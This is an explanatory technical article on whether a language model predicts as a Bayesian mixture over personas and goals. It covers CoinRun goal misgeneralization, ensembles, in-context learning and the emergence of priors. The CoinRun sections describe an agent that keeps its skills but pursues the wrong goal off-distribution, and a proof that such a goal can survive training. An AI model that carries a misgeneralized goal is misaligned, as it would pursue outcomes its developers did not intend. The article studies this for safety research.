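# Whether a single language model is an internal mixture of hypotheses, personas and goals that its context resolves

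## Ensembles, single networks and data that leave the goal open

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its training text comes from many writers with different purposes, beliefs and styles, so a good prediction often depends on the kind of writer or document. Such a model has therefore been described as an internal mixture, meaning a single network whose predictions behave like an average over many hypotheses about who or what is producing the text, with each hypothesis weighted according to the text so far. The hypotheses may concern a task, a persona (a character with a stable set of traits) or a goal (an outcome that a system's choices reliably tend to bring about across situations). The description is relevant to AI safety because training data often fit more than one goal, which leaves it unclear which goal the finished system will pursue in a new situation.

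### Weights, text and context

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and together the weights determine what the network outputs for each input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers produce a base model by running a huge number of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Post-training refines the base model, either with selected examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

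A language model reads text as tokens, which are fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's context is all the text it has received or produced so far. The weights stay fixed during use, as *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains, and only the context changes. Some models accept contexts of up to a million tokens, though they do not track every part of such a long text equally well.

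A change of context can nevertheless change behaviour a great deal. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a capable model will continue in French. This is in-context learning, in which examples or instructions in the context change a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues. How it works inside the network is still largely unknown. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) analyses the basic block of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It shows that running the block with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context but with some of its weights slightly modified.

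Bayes' rule revises the probabilities of hypotheses in light of evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the evidence, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. An off-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data. Two networks that gave the same outputs throughout training may give different outputs on such an input.

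### The CoinRun agent

The standard example of data that fit two goals comes from a video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many different ones as its designers like.

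In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels with a coin always at the right-hand end, and it became good at reaching the coin. When they placed the coin at random instead, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities outside the training distribution but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

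*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the case and notes that the reward contained no mistake. The agent received a reward if and only if it got the coin. But in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so the rewards could not favour one goal over the other. The learning procedure favoured moving right, and Langosco and colleagues suggest this was because it was easier to learn.

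Calling this behaviour a goal needs some care. The agent had two components, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was present. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates typically peaked just before the wall, but the actor continued through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far. "Move right" therefore describes the agent's behaviour better than "move to the wall", but even in this small agent, the actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

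In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the coin mattered little. Their standard agent picked it up in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that only ran and jumped to the right picked it up in 55.50%, and the small difference may be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

A modest amount of data that distinguishes the two goals removes most of the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere. But both remedies relied on people already knowing which two goals the original data failed to distinguish.

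In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) showed when an agent can finish training with the wrong goal. Suppose that the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, and that pursuing the wrong goal can lower the return only on a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. Real training stops within some tolerance ε of the optimum, so if α is no larger than ε, this agent counts as fully trained. With a tolerance of 0.01, levels that distinguish the goals can make up 1% of the training set without ruling out the wrong one. If such levels are common in deployment, the same agent can do very badly there. The theorem proves that this outcome is possible, not how often training will produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that training against an adversary,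 which keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return, would exclude the wrong goal in the ideal case. That method needs access to the levels that distinguish the goals and a correct reward on them.

### Averaging over every network that fits

CoinRun training produced one network, and that network ran right. A Bayesian would object to choosing a single network at all when the data fit several, and would average their predictions instead. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, give the average as

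p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

Here x is an input, y is a possible output, D is the training data and w is one complete setting of a network's weights. The term p(y|x,w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to output y on input x, and p(w|D) is the posterior probability of those weights given the data. The integral sums the product of these two terms over all possible settings of the weights. The result, p(y|x,D), is a posterior predictive, which averages the predictions of all hypotheses, in this case whole networks, in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

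*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) uses Bayes' rule to write the posterior p(w|D) as proportional to the prior p(w) times the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct outputs in the training data. Networks that fit the data badly therefore get little posterior probability. If two networks fit the data equally well, their relative probability is the same as it was under the prior.

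The formula is for learning from labelled examples, so applying it to CoinRun means treating successful runs as examples of correct moves. If coin-seeking and end-seeking networks each start with a prior probability of one half, the odds are still even after 100,000 training levels, because both kinds make the same moves on every level and so give the data the same probability. If the coin is then placed behind the character, the coin-seeking networks might give a probability of 0.9 to turning back and the end-seeking ones 0.1. The average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, an even split that reflects how the data fit both goals equally well. A single end-seeking network gives 0.1, which doesn't show that the data also fit coin-seeking. If end-seeking started out nine times as probable as coin-seeking, it would stay nine times as probable, and the average would be 0.18.

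Wilson and Izmailov treat ordinary training as the limiting case in which one setting of the weights has all the posterior probability. Using a single setting instead of averaging over many loses little if only that setting fits the data well, or if all the plausible networks give the same output for the input in question. Large networks seldom meet the first condition, because many different settings fit the same data about equally well. The second tends to fail on off-distribution inputs.

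Nobody can compute the integral for a large network. The usual approximation is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks with the same architecture, each trained from a different random starting point. With J networks whose weights are w₁ to w_J, the estimate is (1/J) Σ p(y|x,wⱼ). Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, put the practical limit at about 10 to 100 points in a space with millions of dimensions. Even an ensemble of that size needs a lot of memory, because memory use grows in proportion to the number of networks (*Flowing with Confidence*, 2026).

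Researchers dispute how closely so few networks follow the true average. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* objects that separately trained networks are not guaranteed to be samples from the right posterior. Wilson and Izmailov reply that they need not be, because the purpose is to estimate the average, and a few good but different networks do this better than exact samples that may be near-duplicates. On a simple regression problem for which they could compute the answer almost exactly, 50 separately trained networks came closer to it than a standard Bayesian approximation. Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, shows that an ensemble does perform exact Bayesian averaging, but under a prior that is learned from the data and puts all its probability on isolated points. Such an average leaves out any solution that none of the training runs found. There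 is also evidence that the best method depends on the test. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found that large ensembles of ordinary networks did better than ensembles of Bayesian ones on familiar data and worse on off-distribution measures.

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents trained from different random starts. An ensemble of those agents would probably all have run right, and their agreement would have looked like certainty. The ideal average includes every network that fits the training data, so it gives weight to both goals, running right and seeking the coin. An ensemble does so only if at least one of its members seeks the coin.

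Armstrong and colleagues deliberately looked for both goals. Their algorithm compared the training levels with 50 unrewarded levels of the new kind and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. An agent that maximised the average of the two picked up the coin in 65.42% of test levels. After a person indicated which candidate was correct, the figure rose to 71.70%. The algorithm is proprietary and its developers ran the test, so the figures deserve some caution. This agent also averaged rewards, whereas the formula above averages predictions. Still, the result gives a rough idea of how much keeping a second goal can help, even before anyone knows which goal is right.

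### One network as a mixture

A single network with fixed weights always gives the same probabilities for the same context, but those probabilities can be spread over several outputs. If a passage could equally well come from a nurse or a novelist, a good text predictor will divide its probability between the continuations that each would write. The author's occupation is a hidden variable, an unobserved fact that helps to predict what comes next. An internal mixture is the posterior predictive over such hidden variables, computed or approximated by a single network with one set of weights. Training on varied text pushes a network towards this kind of prediction, which averages over possible facts about the text, weighted by their probability given the context. An ensemble instead approximates an average over settings of the weights.

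Despite the similar name, a "mixture of experts" is a way of building a network so that it needs less computation to run. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes the usual design, in which certain layers consist of many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The layer then adds up the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by a number from the router. The terms of this sum are intermediate results in one calculation, even though the formula looks like a mixture of hypotheses, and the choice of experts can change from one token to the next.

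The experts also don't resemble characters or points of view. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, labelled hundreds of them in three models and found that most did narrow jobs, such as completing chemical suffixes or closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A network doesn't need experts to compute an internal mixture, and their presence is no sign that it does.

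If a language model is an internal mixture over goals as well as over tasks and authors, two further claims may follow. The first is that there is no longer a contrast between an ensemble and a single network, because one trained model already contains the alternatives that an ensemble would keep and averages over them as it predicts. The second is that uncertainty about goals moves from training to deployment, because the model has no single goal for training to get right or wrong, and which goal it has depends on the context in which it is used.

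## How a single network trained on text comes to predict like a mixture

Both claims hold only if ordinary training on text can make one network average over alternatives. The way pretraining scores predictions gives us reason to expect that it can.

### The prediction with the lowest expected loss

Pretraining scores a language model by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero. Suppose that after some prefix (the text so far) the next word is "yes" in 70% of cases and "no" in the rest. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. The loss is 0.76 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gives 0.5. For every prefix and any number of possible words, the average loss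 is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

Now suppose that some process generates each document in two steps. It first draws a value of a hidden variable θ, such as the kind of writer, with prior probability p(θ). It then draws the text from the distribution that belongs to that value. The model sees only the text. Its best prediction is still the true probability of the next token given the prefix, and the rules of probability expand this into

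p(next|prefix) = Σ p(next|θ,prefix) p(θ|prefix)

The sum runs over all values of θ. By Bayes' rule, p(θ|prefix) is proportional to p(prefix|θ) p(θ). The sum is a posterior predictive of the same form as the average over networks, but it averages over kinds of writer instead of settings of the weights.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, derive the cost of predicting in any other way. If p is the true distribution of documents and q is the model's, then

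E[−log q(text)] − E[−log p(text)] = D(p‖q) ≥ 0

D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. It is zero only when the two are identical, so the mixture is the only optimum. But the expectation is over documents that the process generates. A prefix that almost never occurs in training contributes almost nothing to the loss, so the loss hardly constrains the model's predictions after it.

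*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) explains that a trained network can reach the optimum only if some setting of its weights produces the mixture's predictions and training finds that setting. Large language models may fail to meet one or both conditions.

Suppose a mixture contains two personas, with 95% of documents coming from A and 5% from B, and each line of a certain context is three times as likely under B as under A. The odds start at 19 to 1 in favour of A. Each line triples B's side of the odds, giving 19 to 3, then 19 to 9, then 19 to 27. B's posterior probability is 0.32 after two lines and 0.59 after three. If B would make the next remark sarcastic with a probability of 0.8 and A with a probability of 0.1, the mixture's probability of sarcasm rises from 0.14 at the start to 0.51 after three lines, only because the context has shifted probability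 from A to B.

This calculation doesn't need a separate model of each persona. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, with a new coin for each sequence and every bias equally likely. Averaging exactly over these infinitely many possible coins gives Laplace's rule, which says that after h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The two counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they contain everything the context reveals about the coin. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) say that in networks trained on many tasks, the weights hold a procedure for updating such statistics and turning them into predictions, and the network's memory holds their current values. In the persona example, the only statistic is B's odds. The network must still encode how A and B write, but it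 can use the same encoding for whatever they have in common, such as grammar.

The coin networks also show a limit on what a context can do. Genewein and colleagues searched for a prefix that would make a network predict as well as possible for a given target. Such a prefix exists for a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, because enough evidence concentrates the posterior on that coin. They found none for an even mixture of a 20% coin and an 80% coin, even when the prefix could contain arbitrary vectors that match no real token. More evidence tends to narrow a posterior to one hypothesis, so a long context is better at selecting one component than at keeping two very different ones equally likely. Training the weights further could produce the two-coin mixture.

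### Documents, prompts and concepts

Xie, Liang and colleagues used this reasoning to explain in-context learning in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Their documents come from hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit tokens as they go. Each move depends only on the current state. Each document has a "concept" that sets the probabilities of the moves. For example, the concept behind short biographies might lead from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation.

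A prompt made of examples does not look like any of these documents. "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" may each resemble a line from a biography, but no biography goes from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The whole prompt is therefore improbable under every concept, including the right one. Standard theorems showing that posteriors narrow as data accumulate typically assume that the data are independent or come from the model's own distribution, and this kind of prompt meets neither condition.

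Xie and colleagues get round this by comparing each wrong concept θ with the prompt's true concept θ*. After n examples, the evidence multiplies the weight of θ relative to θ* by exp(n·rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. In the persona example, r for A against B is −log 3, so A's relative weight shrinks threefold with each line. If rₙ settles at a negative value for every wrong concept, all of them vanish and θ* remains. A distinguishability condition guarantees this:

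Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side is the total evidence for θ* over θ in the k tokens of one example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence at the boundaries between examples. Longer examples increase only the left side. When the condition holds, the model's most probable answer becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows without limit. The theorem does not guarantee that the other probabilities are right. Xie and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the excess error still falls roughly in proportion to 1/k when some concepts are too similar to distinguish.

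The argument depends heavily on the assumptions that the model fits the distribution of training documents exactly and that θ* is among the concepts in training. The second assumption is needed because Bayes' rule cannot raise a hypothesis's probability above zero if its prior is zero.

To test the theory with real networks, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, GINC. It has 1,000 training documents, about 10 million tokens in all, drawn from five equally likely concepts. The prompts contained up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With 64 examples of 10 tokens, it also varied with the network and the size of the vocabulary:

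| Network | Parameters | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time. With the 50-token vocabulary, it had a slightly higher loss on ordinary documents than the two larger transformers (1.35 against 1.33), but it did much better on prompts. Models with nearly equal loss on documents can therefore behave very differently on prompts, as one would expect if training hardly constrains predictions for improbable text.

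When Xie and colleagues trained a network on a single concept, extra examples in the prompt did not improve its predictions. In-context learning also failed when the training documents were random sequences that included every possible transition between tokens, so variety alone was not enough. It failed again on prompts from five concepts that were absent from training, in line with the assumption about θ*.

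### De Finetti's theorem

Xie and colleagues assume that documents are generated from a hidden variable, but for one class of sequences such a variable is always available. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. For example, when a coin of unknown bias is flipped, heads-heads-tails is exactly as probable as heads-tails-heads. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as a process that first draws a hidden variable and then draws every item independently given that variable. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) applies this result to language models. A network that correctly predicts each next item of such a sequence is computing a posterior predictive, whether or not its designers had a hidden variable in mind.

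The whole infinite sequence determines the hidden variable, as *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes, so the variable need not be a separate thing in the world. For a coin, it is the long-run proportion of heads. The text a model generates can therefore reveal its uncertainty about the variable. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) shows that letting a model continue such a sequence many times, and recording the limit each continuation approaches, is equivalent to sampling from the posterior.

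Ordinary text is not exchangeable, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have different probabilities. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) points out that the theorem covers a transformer only if the network's own predictions are exchangeable. The examples in a prompt come closer to this, because shuffling them doesn't change the task. But when Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four examples, accuracy on GINC differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. Some of this variation may be consistent with exact Bayesian prediction. The hidden state in their documents carries over from one token to the next, so even a perfect predictor would treat a reordered prompt somewhat differently.

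### Networks trained to output a posterior predictive

The derivation also implies that anyone who can generate data from a prior can train a network to approximate the matching posterior predictive. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) did this in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, with what they call prior-data fitted networks. They repeatedly drew a function from a chosen prior, generated a small dataset from it, hid some of the labels and trained a transformer to predict them from the rest. As in the earlier proof, they show that the training loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive. The trained network takes a new dataset as context and returns its prediction in one pass.

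The first test used Gaussian processes, a Bayesian technique for fitting curves in which the posterior predictive has an exact formula. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the smoothness and scale of the curves were unknown, no exact formula was available, but the network came closer to the true answer than two standard approximations. It was also more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

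Müller and colleagues also used small neural networks with random weights as the prior. A single transformer then approximated an average over all the small networks that might have generated the data in the context. An ensemble of transformers would instead average over settings of the transformer's own weights.

The method has since become a practical tool. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a network called TabPFN on about 100 million artificial tables generated from random causal graphs. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN outperformed in 2.8 seconds an ensemble of the strongest earlier methods that had four hours of tuning. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) extends the approach to a million rows and still trains only on artificial data.

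Success on real tables shows that the artificial prior is useful, but not that the network computes the exact posterior under that prior. TabPFN-3 averages several passes over rearranged and rescaled copies of the same table, and the rearranging would not help if each pass were exact and the prior treated all columns alike. Comparing a network's predictions directly with the exact answer gives better evidence. *Universal priors* (2026) reports such a comparison for a different statistical problem, with a prior simple enough that the exact Bayesian answer can be computed. The gap between the transformer and the exact answer was small compared with the exact answer's own error.

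### Looking for the posterior inside the network

Because a language model has no known prior for comparison, researchers have looked for the posterior in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models with three to five states. Someone who knows the hidden Markov model but cannot see its current state can still assign a probability to each state. This list of probabilities is called the belief state, a technical term for the posterior they get by applying Bayes' rule after each new token.

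With three states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the points that different sequences lead to form a fractal. Shai and colleagues looked for this fractal in the residual stream, the vector of 64 numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. A linear map from this vector to the triangle reproduced the fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, so the map had not imposed the pattern on the data.

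A network trained to predict only the next token can still keep distinctions that make no difference to that token. Shai and colleagues tested this with a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same next-token probabilities. The distances between activations still matched the distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched next-token probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31). Discarding such distinctions would eventually raise the loss, because they can matter for a later token. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

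These results are consistent with more than one set of hypotheses. As Shai and colleagues note, infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and the network is trained only on the sequences. The data do determine which contexts lead to different predictions about the future. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points to a similar idea in reinforcement learning, where some methods define a state by what it predicts, without positing a hidden cause. Calling a network a mixture over personas is thus one way of dividing up its predictions, and other divisions could fit them equally well.

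Shai and colleagues had not tested how the network computes the belief state. Exact updating goes one token at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) showed how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 does it. Attention, which moves information between positions, starts from the belief that would hold with no evidence and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with smaller corrections for more distant tokens. The sum is an approximation because it treats each token as if it were the only evidence. The next part of the layer turns it into something close to the exact belief state.

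Those networks were trained only on the process they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available language models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. They gave the models strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear map could recover the belief state from the activations, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with a different one, the model's prediction shifted to match the new belief state. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect.

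The evidence has limits that matter for personas. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well, and because next-token probabilities are part of a belief state, the overwriting may have worked only through those probabilities. They also distinguish inferring which process is generating the sequence from inferring that process's current state. The linear maps recovered the current state. A persona corresponds more closely to the process, and the study's only evidence that models infer the process is the gradual improvement in predictions. Shai and colleagues had suggested that a model would have to identify both the user and the user's current state from context, but did not test this.

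### Induction heads and gradient descent

Other explanations of in-context learning start from the network's internal mechanisms. Attention consists of many units called heads, each of which learns which earlier positions to draw on. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveys the evidence, including a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues. They saw in-context learning appear abruptly early in training and argued that induction heads may be its main source in many language models.

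Copying can coincide with Bayesian inference. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment by Edelman and colleagues with sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, and the transition probabilities vary between sequences. The transformers learned "statistical" induction heads, which use how often each token has followed the current one earlier in the sequence. If all transition probabilities are equally likely in advance, the exact posterior predictive depends only on these counts, much as Laplace's rule for a coin depends on the counts of heads and tails. The network here uses the induction head to compute the posterior predictive.

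A second family of explanations compares in-context learning to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error. On this view, the layers of a transformer do something equivalent to training a small model on the examples in the prompt. Dherin and colleagues' result that a context acts like a slight change to some weights belongs to the same family. Much of the evidence comes from transformers trained on linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. According to Zhou and colleagues' survey, Akyürek and colleagues found that these transformers behave like gradient descent or like one of two exact regression methods, depending on depth and noise, and approach the Bayesian answer as they grow wider and deeper.

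Whether real language models work this way is less certain. Deutch and colleagues found only a weak correlation between in-context learning and gradient descent, and questioned the measures behind an earlier positive result. Shen and colleagues objected that some supporting work relied on hand-built weights unlike those of trained models. They also found that the order of examples affects the two procedures differently. Fu and colleagues argued that even on regression problems, the networks' computation resembles Newton's method, which converges much faster than gradient descent.

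These disputes do not bear directly on the Bayesian account, which specifies a network's predictions but not the steps that produce them. For example, ridge regression, one of the exact methods in the regression experiments, fits a line while penalising large coefficients. Its answer is also the average prediction of a Bayesian who expects coefficients to follow a bell curve around zero. A network could reach that answer by gradient descent, Newton's method or a direct formula, and in each case it would predict like the same mixture. In a related result, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, adapting a model's parameters to a context and letting the context steer a fixed model both amount to a form of ridge regression.

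The accounts conflict when they imply different predictions. A head that copied only the latest match would not account for how often other continuations had occurred, and a network that stopped after one gradient step would usually extract less information from its examples than it could. The predictions of both would differ measurably from the posterior predictive distribution.

The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts may also differ over tasks that training never included. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates skill recognition, in which the prompt selects a function learned in pretraining, from skill learning, in which the model fits a new function to the examples. It uses the Bayesian account to explain recognition, while gradient descent seems better suited to learning. The boundary between the two depends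 on the prior, however. A network trained on coins of every bias can predict well for a coin whose exact bias never came up, because its prior already covers that coin. In-context learning failed on the five unseen concepts in GINC, which the prior did not cover.

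## Which mixture a trained network computes

Calling a network Bayesian does not specify its prior, and two networks that follow Bayes' rule exactly can make different predictions from the same evidence if their priors differ. Experiments with small transformers show that training often produces a prior that differs from the set of tasks in the training data, even though a mixture over those tasks has the lowest expected training loss. The prior that training produces depends on the variety of tasks, the size of the network and the length of training.

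### Regression with a limited set of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose a problem in which two different priors both lead to exact formulas. Each task is a list w of eight coefficients. An input x is a list of eight random numbers, and its target y is w·x plus random noise with variance σ² = 0.25. Without seeing w, the transformer reads up to 16 pairs of x and y from a single task and predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

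Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Every training sequence used one of these tasks, with fresh inputs and noise. They varied M up to about a million, and tested each network on its training tasks and on new tasks from the same Gaussian.

Suppose a Bayesian knows that only the M training tasks can occur and that all are equally likely. The best estimate of w is then

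ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here wᵢ is a training task, pᵢ is its posterior probability, and the inner sum runs over the pairs in the context. A task gets less probability the worse it fits those pairs. Raventós and colleagues call this estimator dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error.

If any task from the Gaussian can occur, the best estimate is ridge regression:

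ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the inputs in the context, one per row, y lists their targets, and I is the identity matrix. The training tasks do not appear in this formula.

An example with one coefficient, a slope, shows how much dMMSE and ridge regression can differ. Suppose the training tasks have slopes of +1 and −1, and the context is the single point x = 1, y = 0.4. The slope +1 misses the point by 0.6 and gets a weight of exp(−0.36/0.5) = 0.487. The slope −1 misses by 1.4 and gets a weight of exp(−1.96/0.5) = 0.020. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 0.96 and 0.04, so dMMSE estimates a slope of 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. Ridge regression estimates 0.4/(1 + 0.25) = 0.32. At x = 2, dMMSE predicts 1.84 and ridge regression predicts 0.64.

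With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers did about as well as dMMSE on those tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. As the number of tasks rose further, their performance moved smoothly from matching dMMSE to matching ridge regression. The dMMSE estimator also approaches ridge regression as its list of tasks grows, but the transformers did so with far fewer tasks. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, they matched ridge regression even on new tasks midway between two training tasks, where dMMSE still failed.

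Performance changed gradually, but Raventós and colleagues found a sharper threshold in the effect of more training. With 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, showing the network more sequences per task moved its predictions towards dMMSE and away from ridge regression. Above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, more sequences moved its predictions closer to ridge regression. Even the shortest runs at 2¹⁵ tasks included about 3,900 sequences per task, so a lack of repetition doesn't explain the result. Networks above the threshold had a higher training loss than dMMSE would have achieved, but they could solve tasks they had never seen.

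One possible explanation is that the network stores so many tasks only imprecisely. To test this, the researchers replaced each task in dMMSE's prior with a small Gaussian around it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this smoothed version. The threshold also depended on the network and its training. It fell to between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks for a smaller transformer, and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it too. It rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ when the number of coefficients went from 8 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number.

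The "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means non-Bayesian relative to the training tasks, since ridge regression is itself Bayesian with a wider prior.

### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, extended the comparison beyond regression. Their memorizing predictor is the posterior predictive whose prior contains only the tasks used in training. Their generalizing predictor has a prior over the whole distribution from which those tasks came. They trained transformers in three settings:

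| Setting | What the network predicts | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The type of the next ball from an urn | Averages over the urns used in training | Adds one to the count of each type, as in Laplace's rule |
| Linear regression | The target for a new input | dMMSE | Ridge regression |
| Classification | The label of a noisy copy of an earlier item | Compares the copy with all items used in training | Compares the copy with items in the context and copies a label |

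In all three, the networks behaved mostly like one predictor or the other, with a narrow transition between them. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled a network's prediction h as an average of the memorizing prediction M and the generalizing prediction G:

h = s·M + (1 − s)·G, with s = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

The share s is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor, and η is the logarithm of its odds:

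η = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − log 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the two predictors' average losses on training sequences. K_G and K_M are their complexities, measured as the length of the shortest program that implements each one. That length cannot be computed in general, so the researchers estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and data. The three free parameters are γ, which scales the evidence from training; α, which makes that evidence grow more slowly than N; and β, which sets how steeply the penalty rises with complexity.

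The formula describes a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, but its complexity grows with the number of tasks it must store. Early in training, the complexity term is the larger of the two and favours the generalizing predictor. As N grows, the loss term can become larger. When η is zero, each predictor has a share of one half, and the slope in the earlier example would be 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.62.

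Wurgaft and colleagues tested this model on 72 combinations of setting, network size, context length and dimension, each with 11 training runs. They fitted the three parameters on some numbers of tasks and training steps, then tested the model on the rest. On average, it explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' regression predictions and matched 92% of their classifications. In the urn setting, its predictions had a mean rank correlation of 0.97 with the transformers' predictions. Leaving out any of the three parameters made the fit worse.

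These figures are impressive for a model with three parameters, but in three classification conditions the researchers multiplied the generalizing predictor's code length, their estimate of its complexity, by five to get a good fit. They also tested the model only on sequences from training tasks, so the fit doesn't show that the same shares would hold for new tasks.

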